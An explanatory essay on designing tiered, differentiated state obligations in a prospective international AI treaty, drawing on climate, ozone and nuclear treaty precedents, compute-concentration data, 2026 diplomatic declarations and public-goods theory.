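# Differentiated Obligations by Capability Tier in an AI Treaty

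## Why an AI treaty might give states different duties

A differentiated obligation is a treaty duty whose content, amount, timing or supervision differs from one party to another. Governments have written such duties into agreements on climate, the ozone layer and nuclear weapons, usually because the states differed too much for one rule to suit them all. Negotiators of a treaty on advanced AI would face an extreme case of this, because two countries have about four-fifths of the computing power that AI runs on and most of the rest of the world has very little. As of December 2026, no binding treaty limits the development of the most capable AI systems, so anyone drafting a tiered one has to work from proposals, declarations, domestic laws and the record of older treaties.

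A party is a state, or a regional organisation such as the European Union, that has agreed to carry out a treaty's duties. A government normally signs the treaty first, which signals intent, and ratifies it later, often after a vote in its parliament. Only ratification commits it to the duties in full, and they become binding only when enough others have ratified for the treaty to enter into force.

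International law treats states as sovereign equals. Tuvalu and the United States have one vote each in the UN General Assembly, and neither owes a treaty duty that it has not accepted. This need for consent often leads equal states to agree to unequal duties. Any state may stay out, so the treaty has to be worth joining for every government whose membership matters, and a treaty with identical duties often isn't. Under a ban on training AI systems above a certain size, for example, a state with no data centre able to do such training would give up nothing today (though perhaps something later), while the United States would be restraining some of its most valuable companies. A duty to set up a national inspectorate for AI chips would have the opposite effect. The United States could easily afford one, but a government with a handful of AI specialists would have to assign them to inspect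 almost no chips. Unequal duties can reduce such burdens to a level each government can defend at home. Climate negotiators call their version "common but differentiated responsibilities".

### What a treaty can vary

A tier is a group of parties with the same set of duties, and the common core is the set of duties that bind every party. Drafters can vary six things between tiers. The AI examples below are illustrative and do not come from any existing text.

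| What varies | A treaty that does it | What it could mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the duty | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear weapons to every party except the five that had tested one before 1967 | Only states with leading AI developers must license large training runs |
| Amount | The Kyoto Protocol on climate gave the EU an 8% emissions cut, Japan 6% and developing countries none | Different ceilings on the number of AI chips |
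| Start date | The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer gave developing countries ten extra years | States with few chips begin reporting later |
| Supervision | Non-nuclear parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept international inspection of their nuclear material; the five nuclear-armed parties need not | Resident inspectors at the largest sites, written declarations elsewhere |
| Help | Richer parties to the Montreal Protocol pay into a fund that covers poorer parties' costs | Access to chips or models, or training for evaluators |
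| Votes | Members of the International Monetary Fund vote in rough proportion to their financial quotas | Extra voting weight for states with the most at stake |

Negotiators can trade a state's rights against its duties, for instance by offering it more votes in return for closer inspection. The most capable states need not bear the heaviest duties. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five most heavily armed parties have the lightest supervision, an arrangement that has drawn complaints for half a century. Drafters of an AI treaty who want to give more capable states heavier duties would have to justify that choice.

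### Counting capability

To sort states by AI capability, drafters need something they can count. They usually start with computing power because chips are physical objects with owners and locations. The word "compute" refers to two different quantities that are easy to confuse.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Installed compute is the stock of AI chips in a place or under an owner. Since chips differ in speed, analysts usually convert them into the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used chip from the American firm Nvidia. A rough calculation connects the two. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and a real training run might achieve 40% of that. Ten thousand of them running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would therefore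 perform

10,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Installed compute thus shows what someone could train, unlike training compute, which measures training that has taken place. The same 10,000 chips might spend those 100 days answering users' questions instead of training a model.

A frontier developer is an organisation, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains models at or near the highest current capability. Its chips are often in another country, so two states have a claim to regulate them: the host state, where the chips are, and the home state, where the company that controls them has its headquarters.

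### Where the chips and the models are

The best current figures come from *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. About 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States, 10% in China (counting the chips that China makes itself), and 18% in all other countries. The gap is widening. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research. Epoch's analysts can rely mainly on customs records because firms in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips.

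China's share of the world's AI hardware depends a good deal on the unit of measurement. China reportedly has about 18% of the world's AI chips, nearly double its share of computing power, because Chinese buyers rely on slower chips and face export controls. Smuggling would also make it harder for a treaty secretariat to establish China's true total. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's compute.

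Other counts show a similar concentration, though they measure different things. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI estimated that about 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15% is in China. A chart in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, uses Epoch's data and shows the whole European Union below 5%. Britain, Germany and Japan, all older scientific powers, have declined to what *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes as marginal roles.

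The field is even smaller at the very top. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that Epoch AI counted just over 60 giant AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026, and that only three of the top 60 were in China. Together, the giant data centres come to about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

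All these numbers go out of date quickly. Liang's figures, taken at face value, imply a world total of around 44 million H100-equivalents. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), gives 17.1 million and a growth rate of 3.3 times a year. The two counts may differ in scope, but at that rate 17.1 million would grow to 44 million in about ten months.

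Ownership of AI compute is as concentrated as its location. Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though it cautions that its data miss some owners. Developers can also rent chips through cloud services from wherever they are, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns. If a French laboratory trained a model in a Malaysian data centre owned by an American cloud company, three governments would have some connection to that training run.

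The wider AI supply chain is also hard to divide by country. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, split it into 137 elements and recorded separately where firms have their headquarters and where production takes place. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but only one is located in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one, while four are located in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov stress that neither link alone shows that the government controls the activity. Taiwan is the most awkward case. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, but Taiwan is not a UN member and might have trouble joining a treaty.

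Poleg's public dashboard, based on Epoch's database of notable AI models, totals the estimated training compute behind each year's releases by country. The United States and China account for nearly all of it. The chart covers only the models in that database, but only a very large omission would change this result. On present evidence, a top tier of states with frontier developers would have these two countries as its obvious members, with the third country far behind.

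### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Governments have concluded one binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Parties commit to keeping the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects exemptions for most private-sector activity and for national security to limit the treaty's effect. Those exemptions cover much of what frontier developers do.

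The convention is also not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed 20 states and the EU as signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The United States signed the convention on the day it opened for signature but has not ratified it. China took no part in the negotiations and has not signed.

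Hoxtell describes a trade-off in those negotiations between depth (how precise and demanding the duties are) and breadth (how many governments will accept them). The European Commission and many EU states chose breadth. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and Britain, pressed for flexibility, particularly over private companies. The final text lets each party decide how to deal with private actors. According to declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway will apply the convention's principles to them, the EU will do so through its own AI Act, and Ukraine opted for "other appropriate measures". The parties' duties therefore differ, but according to each party's choice rather than its capability. A tiered treaty might ease the trade-off by placing demanding duties on the few states that host frontier development and lighter ones on the rest.

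On 21 September 2026, the office of the President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a one-page statement from leaders or foreign ministers of 20 states and the President of the European Commission. The states are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". They do not define those thresholds or specify any duty, beyond a meeting, that would follow from crossing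 one.

At the UN General Assembly on 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, urged governments to consider a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A framework convention is a broad treaty that sets principles and institutions and leaves detailed obligations for later, as the UN climate convention did. Balakrishnan thought it was too late to ask for a halt in development, and he wanted every state, including those without advanced models, to have a stake in the outcome. President Erdoğan of Türkiye called in his own speech for a common international legal framework. Garekar also describes the Call for Control as a demand for binding government oversight, but this overstates its wording, since its signatories committed only to "explore" the new institution.

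On 9 November the leaders of nine states and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The states were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Microsoft was the only signatory among the five firms that own most of the world's AI compute.

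Neither the United States nor China signed the Call for Control or the Paris Declaration. According to Tanner and colleagues, President Trump ordered a voluntary framework in June under which developers give the American government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. China is building a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai, with the stated purpose of cooperation on innovation, and 29 countries have signed the agreement to establish it. The two governments have begun tentative efforts to set up a dialogue with each other on AI safety, according to Garekar.

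None of these agreements, declarations or proposals divides states into tiers. The Paris signatories came closest to dividing up responsibility, which they assigned to all actors "based on their role in this ecosystem", meaning their role as policymakers or developers. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks and to keep the means to shut their models down. Policymakers promised secure channels for whistleblowers and recognised a need for clearer rules on liability. The governments of Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom took on the same commitments.

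## Choosing the reason for unequal duties

A government that accepts a heavier duty than others will have to explain why, and the explanation affects who else owes the duty and how long it lasts. Suppose a treaty requires the United States to pay for AI inspectors in poorer countries. If the reason is that American companies created the risk, the United States must keep paying even if it becomes poor. If the reason is American wealth, Switzerland should pay too. If the payment is only meant to persuade other states to sign, fairness hardly matters, but those states may ask for more at the next meeting.

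Drafters have four reasons to choose from, and each leads somewhere different in an AI treaty.

| Reason | Who would owe more | When the extra duty would end |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the harm | States whose companies built or released the models behind today's risks | Perhaps never, since the past does not change |
| Ability to pay or act | Rich states and states with many AI specialists, including some with no frontier developer | When other states catch up |
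| Danger now | States where frontier training is going on | When the training stops or becomes safe |
| Getting states to join | Whoever will still sign on those terms | When the parties strike a new bargain |

The list is close to one that Susan Biniaz, a State Department lawyer, gave in a 2002 talk, which the United States (2024) later submitted to the International Court of Justice. She named five purposes: past contribution, greater capacity, a country's special situation, its different priorities, and broad participation. Special situations and priorities mostly matter to negotiators because they can keep a state from joining. Present danger is not on her list, probably because a country that polluted last year is usually still polluting this year. She said that a distinction between parties may be "inappropriate or illogical" and still be worth making if it leads more of them to join.

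### The climate principle

Under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), all states share a duty to address a problem but owe different contributions. Brechin (2025), in *Top-Down to Bottom-Up*, traces the argument to the UN's 1972 environment conference in Stockholm, where many developing countries objected that they would sacrifice their growth to deal with pollution from industrialised ones.

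Principle 7 of the Rio Declaration, a non-binding text that governments adopted in 1992, gives two grounds for unequal duties. States have differentiated responsibilities because of their "different contributions to global environmental degradation". Developed countries also acknowledge a particular responsibility because of the pressure they put on the environment and "the technologies and financial resources they command". A state may therefore owe more because it has done more damage or because it has more resources, and the two tests may identify different states.

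The word "responsibilities" can mislead. Barral writes in *Common but Differentiated Responsibilities and Justice* that, in the strict legal sense, a state is responsible when it has failed to carry out an international obligation. Under CBDR, a state can have responsibilities without having breached any obligation, and the word means something closer to a share of a common task.

Diplomats negotiating the UN climate convention in the same months chose their words more carefully because the convention would be binding. Article 3(1) calls on parties to protect the climate in accordance with their common but differentiated responsibilities "and respective capabilities", and concludes that developed countries "should take the lead". It does not mention who caused the problem. The preamble notes that most emissions had come from developed countries, but Rajamani (2026), in *Untangling the Gordian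 knot*, explains that negotiators deliberately avoided linking this fact to responsibility. Under Article 4, all parties have general commitments, such as cooperating in research. Developed states listed by name in the convention must also act to limit their emissions, and a smaller group of them must help developing countries with the costs.

Biniaz, who negotiated the principle for the United States, said its ambiguity was intentional. The wording let developed countries sign even though they disagreed about why they should act first. Some accepted that they should because of the greenhouse gases they had put into the atmosphere. Others asked how they could be responsible for something they had not known was harmful, and said they would act first because they had the means.

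Article 2(2) of the 2015 Paris Agreement adds the phrase "in the light of different national circumstances" to the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) and respective capabilities. The phrase came out of an understanding between the United States and China the year before. American diplomats took it to mean that a state's duties would change with its economy. Chinese and Indian diplomats thought it changed nothing, since capabilities had always varied over time. The Paris Agreement has no list of developed states, and each party sets its own emissions target. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023), a study of what poorer states might achieve in AI diplomacy, attributes much of CBDR's prominence in the final text to India's persistence.

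### Rule of law or negotiating phrase

The United States has from the beginning resisted treating CBDR as law. At Rio it filed a statement that Principle 7 recognised developed countries' "special leadership role", based on their wealth and expertise, but implied no international obligation for them and no lesser responsibility for other countries. In the climate talks it secured wording under which the principles in Article 3 merely "guide" the parties. In its comments to the International Court of Justice, the United States (2024) still argued that CBDR is neither a general principle of law nor customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and believe they must.

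Biniaz set out the objection at length in 2002, giving her own opinion and not necessarily her government's. She thought the principle unnecessary because the Montreal Protocol had given developing countries extra time in 1987, five years before Principle 7, and she considered the protocol the most sophisticated example of differentiation available. She also thought the principle did harm. Negotiators who used to argue about the length of a grace period now argued about whether CBDR applied, and those who invoked it often had no idea what should follow if it did. Developing countries had even cited it as a reason not to help fund the UN Environment Programme. She said that everybody has to know a rule for it to count as law, and that CBDR fell so far short that she would not call it "soft law", the lawyers' term for norms that carry some weight without binding anyone.

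Leclerc (2021), in a chapter of *Debating Climate Law* that the United States also submitted, was more sympathetic to the aim but no more convinced. He credited the phrase with keeping the climate talks going, but suspected that each of the convention's 197 parties understood it differently.

Charles Di Leva, a World Bank lawyer on the same panel as Biniaz, replied that such principles develop because people need common ways of looking at hard problems. He compared CBDR to being a good neighbour. Cullet, in *Differential Treatment in Environmental Law*, likewise says that unequal duties express concerns about equity that have run through environmental disputes between rich and poor countries for decades. Neither point really answers Biniaz, who did not object to unequal duties as such. A better answer is that a growing number of judges in national courts use the principle to help decide whether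 a government is doing its "fair share" on climate. Galvao Ferreira describes these cases in *Common but Differentiated Responsibilities and Respective Capabilities*, although she calls the case law nascent and at times inconsistent. Biniaz had shown that negotiators can write good differentiated duties without the principle, but the phrase can have effects that its drafters did not plan. Anyone who puts CBDR into the preamble of an AI treaty to satisfy one group of states should expect a judge to use it later.

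### The International Court of Justice in 2025

On 23 July 2025, the Court answered the UN General Assembly's question about what international law requires of states on climate change. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but they may be persuasive and can serve as evidence of what the law is, according to the Congressional Research Service's *World Court Details Countries' Climate Obligations*.

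The Court said clearly that sharing the burden equitably means considering states' historical and current contributions to emissions as well as their present capabilities and national circumstances. This was a large step. Rajamani found only one reference to "historical responsibility" in the decisions that parties had taken under the climate treaties, from 2010, when the Mexican chair of the talks gave exhausted delegates a take-it-or-leave-it text. The Court also described a "spectrum" of states, including many that have grown much richer since 1992 and now emit a great deal. It took the words added in Paris to mean that a state's status as developed or developing is "not static". Judge Xue objected that about 110 states would fall between the developed and the least developed, with no criteria for identifying them. Rajamani responds that the climate treaties have no credible criteria for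 any of their categories.

The judges were much vaguer about CBDR's legal status. They held that it creates no new obligations but helps in interpreting treaties and working out customary rules. One such rule is the duty to prevent significant environmental harm, which binds states whether or not they have joined a climate treaty. The Court tied the standard of care under this duty to a state's capabilities, so that a state owes more as it develops, and did not mention past emissions. Rajamani, who was counsel for Vanuatu in the case, calls the omission telling. For a drafter working outside climate law, it suggests that capability is the safer basis for unequal duties and that the role of past contribution may depend on what a particular treaty provides.

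The Court also gave no numbers. Petel points out in *Cooperation Without Justice?* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the Court never chose between equal emissions allowances for every person and allowances in proportion to past emissions, which would reward past polluters. These two ways of sharing the burden give nearly opposite results.

### Past training runs and past emissions

Even in climate, where the physics is well understood, states dispute how much each has contributed in the past. The Court cited a UN scientific estimate that developed countries produced 57% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019. The United States had told the Court that countries outside the climate convention's list of developed states caused slightly over 54% of the warming since 1850, and nearly 70% of the warming since 1992. The American figures also include methane and deforestation.

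An AI treaty based on past contribution would need a similar record, and it is hard to say what should go into it. Some of the carbon dioxide from a power station of 1900 is still in the air. A training run from 2020 leaves nothing comparable behind unless somebody keeps the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers but cannot recall weights it has published for anyone to download, so published weights are the closest thing AI has to an emission. A record of past compute could therefore rank companies in the wrong order, because one that published a fairly capable model may have added more to today's risk than one that used ten times as much compute to train a model it has since retired.

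AI's past is also very short. If the compute used for training grew 3.3-fold a year, Stanford's rate for the world's AI compute as a whole, the most recent year would account for

1 − 1/3.3 ≈ 70%

of all the training compute ever used, and the most recent two years for about 91%. A state's historical contribution would be almost the same as its current activity, at least until growth slowed.

Ignorance is a weaker excuse in AI than in climate. The United States dates states' general awareness of the climate risk to the late 1980s, after more than a century of industrial emissions. In AI the warnings came early. The American and Chinese governments both joined the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international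 organisation based in Beijing, lists policies in which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta themselves link their models' capabilities to possible risks. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the legal argument that designers who know they cannot predict a system's effects, and who go ahead despite a grave risk, should bear more responsibility for it. But that argument concerns the people who build a system and the state's duty to hold them to account, so it is a good case for liability after an accident but a poor reason to keep a whole country in a higher tier, particularly if its companies have stopped the dangerous work.

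### Ability and danger

Most greenhouse gas emissions no longer come from the states best able to deal with climate change. According to US figures, countries outside the climate convention's list of developed countries produced 71% of the world's emissions in 2022, and many of those countries are poor. In AI, the states that create the danger are much more often the ones able to address it. Training a frontier model takes chips, money and engineers, and a state with all of these can also staff a testing institute. For frontier training, the United States and China would rank highest on both ability and danger.

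*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who assigned the highest responsibility for addressing AI risks to the developers of general-purpose models and nearly as much to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Because the survey's definition of responsibility combined obligation, capability and causal influence, its results can't show whether the actors who cause the danger are also the ones able to reduce it.

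The states that host dangerous AI are not always the ones able to oversee it. A small state may host an enormous data centre that belongs to a foreign company and employ hardly anyone who understands what happens inside. Switzerland could pay for a good deal of oversight while hosting very little of the danger. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) gives richer countries (the "Global North") an average score of 55 for their governance of AI and poorer ones (the "Global South") 27. It found evidence that governments were implementing their existing frameworks in 66% of cases in the North and 45% in the South. The index covers responsible AI in general, so it is only indirect evidence about who could supervise a frontier developer, but the gap is unlikely to be smaller for that harder task.

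Another difference from climate, which may matter more, is that one uncontrolled AI system could be enough to cause a disaster. Greenhouse gases add up, so a climate treaty that exempts poor states still reduces warming through the cuts other states make. For some AI risks, however, a regulatory gap in one country could endanger every country. The World Internet Conference report calls this the "barrel effect", because a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. Exempting states without frontier developers would do almost no harm today, but it could defeat the treaty if a developer then moved to one of them.

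### Extra duties or a privilege

Under the climate treaties, the capable states do more. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five nuclear-armed parties keep their nuclear weapons, though Article I forbids them to transfer those weapons or help other states acquire them. The other parties give up nuclear weapons and in return get access to peaceful nuclear technology. Duties were divided this way because more nuclear-armed states would have made the world more dangerous, and the existing ones would not have joined a treaty that disarmed them at once.

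An AI treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty might let the United States and China keep training frontier models if they promised not to share the weights, while all other parties stayed below a ceiling. Washington and Beijing would accept this more readily than a treaty that limited only them. The problem with using participation as the reason for unequal duties is that it favours whichever states can most easily stay out. The Kyoto Protocol had the same problem in reverse. It suited developing countries by giving them no targets, but the United States never ratified it and Canada later withdrew.

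Poorer states would have grounds to object. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* reports a fear that limits on AI development would prevent less developed countries from catching up with larger economies, and a nuclear-style treaty would write that outcome into law. The nuclear record is also mixed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, notes that the nuclear treaty probably limited the number of nuclear states, though India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons outside it and North Korea did so after leaving. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects other doubts about using the nuclear inspection agency as a model for AI. Private actors play a much larger role in AI, the technology moves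 faster than institutions do, and governments have had no common shock like Hiroshima to make them agree on the risks.

The choice between the two patterns depends on which danger governments have in mind. If they mainly fear that terrorists or reckless regimes will obtain powerful models, it makes some sense to confine those models to a few states. If they fear that developers will lose control of a system more capable than any before it, a privilege for the leading states would exempt the activity that worries them. Drafters could also adopt nuclear-style inspection without the privilege. *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, proposes something like this, in which states would update their commitments over time, as they do under the Paris Agreement, and use testing and verification where they don't trust one another.

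### Whether AI rules should depend on the state at all

Several authors want to apply CBDR directly to AI. Stone (2004) had already extended it to all "risk-related global public goods", including peace and public health. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) uses the climate version as its main example of law that ties duties to what each actor can do.

The World Internet Conference report, led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, proposes a "differentiated responsibility-sharing mechanism" based on each country's development, technological capacity and governance. Past contribution is not among the criteria. The leading developers would be responsible for assessing and governing the risks of frontier models, and the people and countries affected by those risks would have a right to supervise. The report's main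 criticism is that developing countries carry heavy compliance burdens under rules they had little part in writing. It cites a UN count in which 118 of the 193 member states took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives.

Ullah and Sohail (2025), in *Regulating AI Across Borders*, propose a binding treaty with general obligations for all states and further commitments that increase with capacity. They model it on the Paris Agreement and approve of letting each state determine its own contribution. This would do little harm in a country with few AI chips, but it would let the United States and China, which have the most to restrain, decide how much restraint to accept. Brechin criticises the Paris Agreement for relying on peer pressure, which is unlikely to have much effect on two rivals in a technological race.

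The opposing view bases duties on the AI system instead of the state. Ullah and Sohail also report an argument by Lee, Floridi and Taddeo that risk depends on how AI functions in its social and technical setting, not only on how regulators classify the technology. For a treaty, this implies that the same system in the same use should face the same rule in Kenya as in California. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement is stricter still, and distinguishes mainly between members and outsiders. No party may develop artificial superintelligence, whatever its wealth or history, and where a lesser activity is acceptable only under international supervision, only parties may carry it out.

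An advantage of uniform rules is that developers cannot move to a state with weaker ones. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) suggests that the strongest argument for involving more states in AI governance is that a regime must be global to be effective. This argument supports giving every state the same prohibitions, but also making whatever concessions are needed to get them to join.

A licensing rule for very large training runs would put most of the burden on the United States and China, even with the same wording for all parties. Such a rule is an activity trigger, which takes effect only where a specified activity occurs. It requires no agreement about historical guilt, and a poor state cannot claim exemption from it. By contrast, the risk provisions in the Council of Europe's AI convention apply to AI systems at large and do not respond to the capabilities of general-purpose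 models, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

Present danger is thus the best of the four reasons for deciding who must accept limits and testing, but it can't determine who pays for them. A government with one large foreign data centre and a handful of specialists might owe the same duties as the United States but be unable to carry them out without money, inspectors or more time. Its limited ability is the reason to provide that help. Securing participation can also justify temporary concessions, such as a later start date. A permanent exemption for the states that do the frontier training would bring them into the treaty without limiting most of the danger.

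## Deciding which duties must bind every state

How much a treaty loses by exempting one state depends on how the parties' efforts combine. Some results depend on the total of everyone's efforts, some on the weakest effort and some on the single best one. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gave each case a formula. If x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n states, and X is the benefit they all enjoy, then:

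- under summation, X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- under the weakest-link rule, X = the smallest of x₁ … xₙ
- under the best-shot rule, X = the largest of x₁ … xₙ

Suppose 192 of the UN's 193 members do everything a treaty requires and one does nothing. Under summation, where the benefit depends on total effort, the world still gets 99.5% of the possible benefit if all states count equally. It gets none under the weakest-link rule, where the benefit depends on the state that does least, and all of it under the best-shot rule, where the benefit depends on the state that does most.

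Climate change follows the summation rule, so climate treaties can include generous exemptions. The poorest tenth of the world's people have produced less than 1% of carbon dioxide emissions, according to a figure cited in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025). A treaty could exempt them entirely and still cover 99% of emissions.

The three rules also give states different reasons to contribute. Hirshleifer showed that the shortfall in voluntary effort is smallest under the weakest-link rule, where no one can make up for another's neglect, and largest under the best-shot rule, where everyone can hope that somebody else will do the job. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this prediction in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* and found strong support for it.

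The economist Scott Barrett applied the same distinction to governments in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). His clearest weakest-link case is smallpox, which could return from any country that still had it. Eradication cost about $100 million more than continued control would have, and was worth about $1.35 billion a year to the world. Once every other country had eliminated the disease, the last one had a strong reason to do so too, because it could then stop vaccinating. Even so, the programme nearly failed. Some poor countries could not have eliminated smallpox without outside money, and because exempting them would have ruined the programme, they needed help to do what every other country did.

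### Training bans and model weights

A ban on a dangerous kind of training, such as training a system its developers could not control, is close to a pure weakest-link duty, because a single such system in an exempt state could cause a disaster.

This assumes that the exempt state, or someone operating there, could build the system. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy about 290,000 H100s for 100 days, by the method used earlier for 10,000 chips. The world's giant data centres average about 200,000 H100-equivalents. If dangerous systems need that much compute, exempting a state with a few hundred chips would make no difference this year. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that only the richest companies and states will be able to afford frontier training if cost trends continue.

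However, the cost at the frontier can rise while the cost of any fixed level of capability falls, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If they cut the requirement by two-thirds every year (a rate chosen only for illustration), the run that needs 290,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in three years, and many more states could host it. An exemption that was harmless when governments signed the treaty might cover a dangerous site before they could agree on an amendment.

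Drafters can decide who should be under the ban without first settling how hard dangerous systems are to build. If the systems are very hard to build, a universal ban takes almost nothing from a state that couldn't build one anyway. If they are easier to build, the ban has to be universal to work. Even under a universal ban, the burden of proving compliance can be much lighter for states with few chips.

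The smallpox comparison is too hopeful in one respect. The last country to eliminate smallpox gained by joining in, but the last country outside an AI ban might hope to gain by being the only one with the forbidden system, particularly if its leaders believed they could control it. When the last state still prefers to hold out, Barrett treats the case as a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting, whatever the others do. Such a ban needs enforcement as well as wording that binds every state.

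Protecting model weights is a weakest-link duty among the states that have copies. If a company keeps a dangerous model in data centres in five countries, a thief only needs to get into the least secure one. The other 188 UN members have no copy to protect, so a universal duty would require nothing of them until a company brought them one. A small state might then have to defend a data centre against a foreign intelligence service, which it probably could not do alone. The treaty could forbid companies from storing such weights at any site that falls below a common security standard. The company would then bear most of the cost, and the host state would not have to promise security it cannot provide.

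### Reports, research and money

Routine incident reports add up, so an account of a failed safety test in Brazil is useful even if Chile never files one. But in an emergency that crosses borders, one government's silence can leave all the others unprepared. When SARS broke out in China, the international health rules required states to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. The Chinese authorities kept the outbreak secret without breaking those rules, and the disease spread around the world within weeks. Governments have since improved the rules, as Barrett notes. For AI, the duty to report a serious incident quickly should bind every state and not depend on a closed list of known dangers. States with little AI could file routine reports less often.

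Safety research is mostly a best-shot good. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software behaves as specified. A method discovered in one laboratory could help developers everywhere, as the American polio vaccines helped countries that had spent nothing on them. Requiring every state to run an AI safety laboratory would therefore waste a lot of scarce talent, and it would make more sense to require research from the states with frontier developers.

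Without an obligation, those states would probably pay only for the research they need. The United States had reason to study polio because it had epidemics of its own to stop, while diseases found only in poor countries attracted far less research. AI failures that occur mainly in languages few engineers speak could be neglected in the same way. Sharing the results is also difficult because some safety research makes models more capable. For example, better tools for understanding what happens inside a model might help a developer supervise it but also help a rival build a stronger one. Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing such work through trusted intermediaries or disclosing only parts of it. A treaty can therefore require states to do more research than it requires them to publish.

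Money follows the summation rule, since a dollar from Norway buys as much inspection as a dollar from the United States. So contributions can differ widely, and a poor state can pay nothing without endangering anyone. But contributions should probably be compulsory. Members of the World Health Organization set compulsory shares for about a third of the outside money spent on smallpox. The rest came from bilateral aid and voluntary gifts, and Barrett calls the voluntary part "miserly".

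### How exemptions attract activity

The argument so far has treated the activity in each state as fixed, but an exemption can increase it. When one group of countries restricts a polluting industry, the industry's costs rise there and producers elsewhere gain an advantage. Economists call this leakage. Even a small emitter's exemption can lead to much more pollution if factories can move there.

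The industrial countries negotiating the Montreal Protocol wanted to stop production of ozone-destroying chemicals from shifting to developing countries outside the treaty. In 1990 they agreed to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying, and states that stayed out faced trade restrictions. The 2025 proposal for a nuclear-style AI agreement would also penalize staying out, by allowing only states that accept international safeguards to import the most advanced chips.

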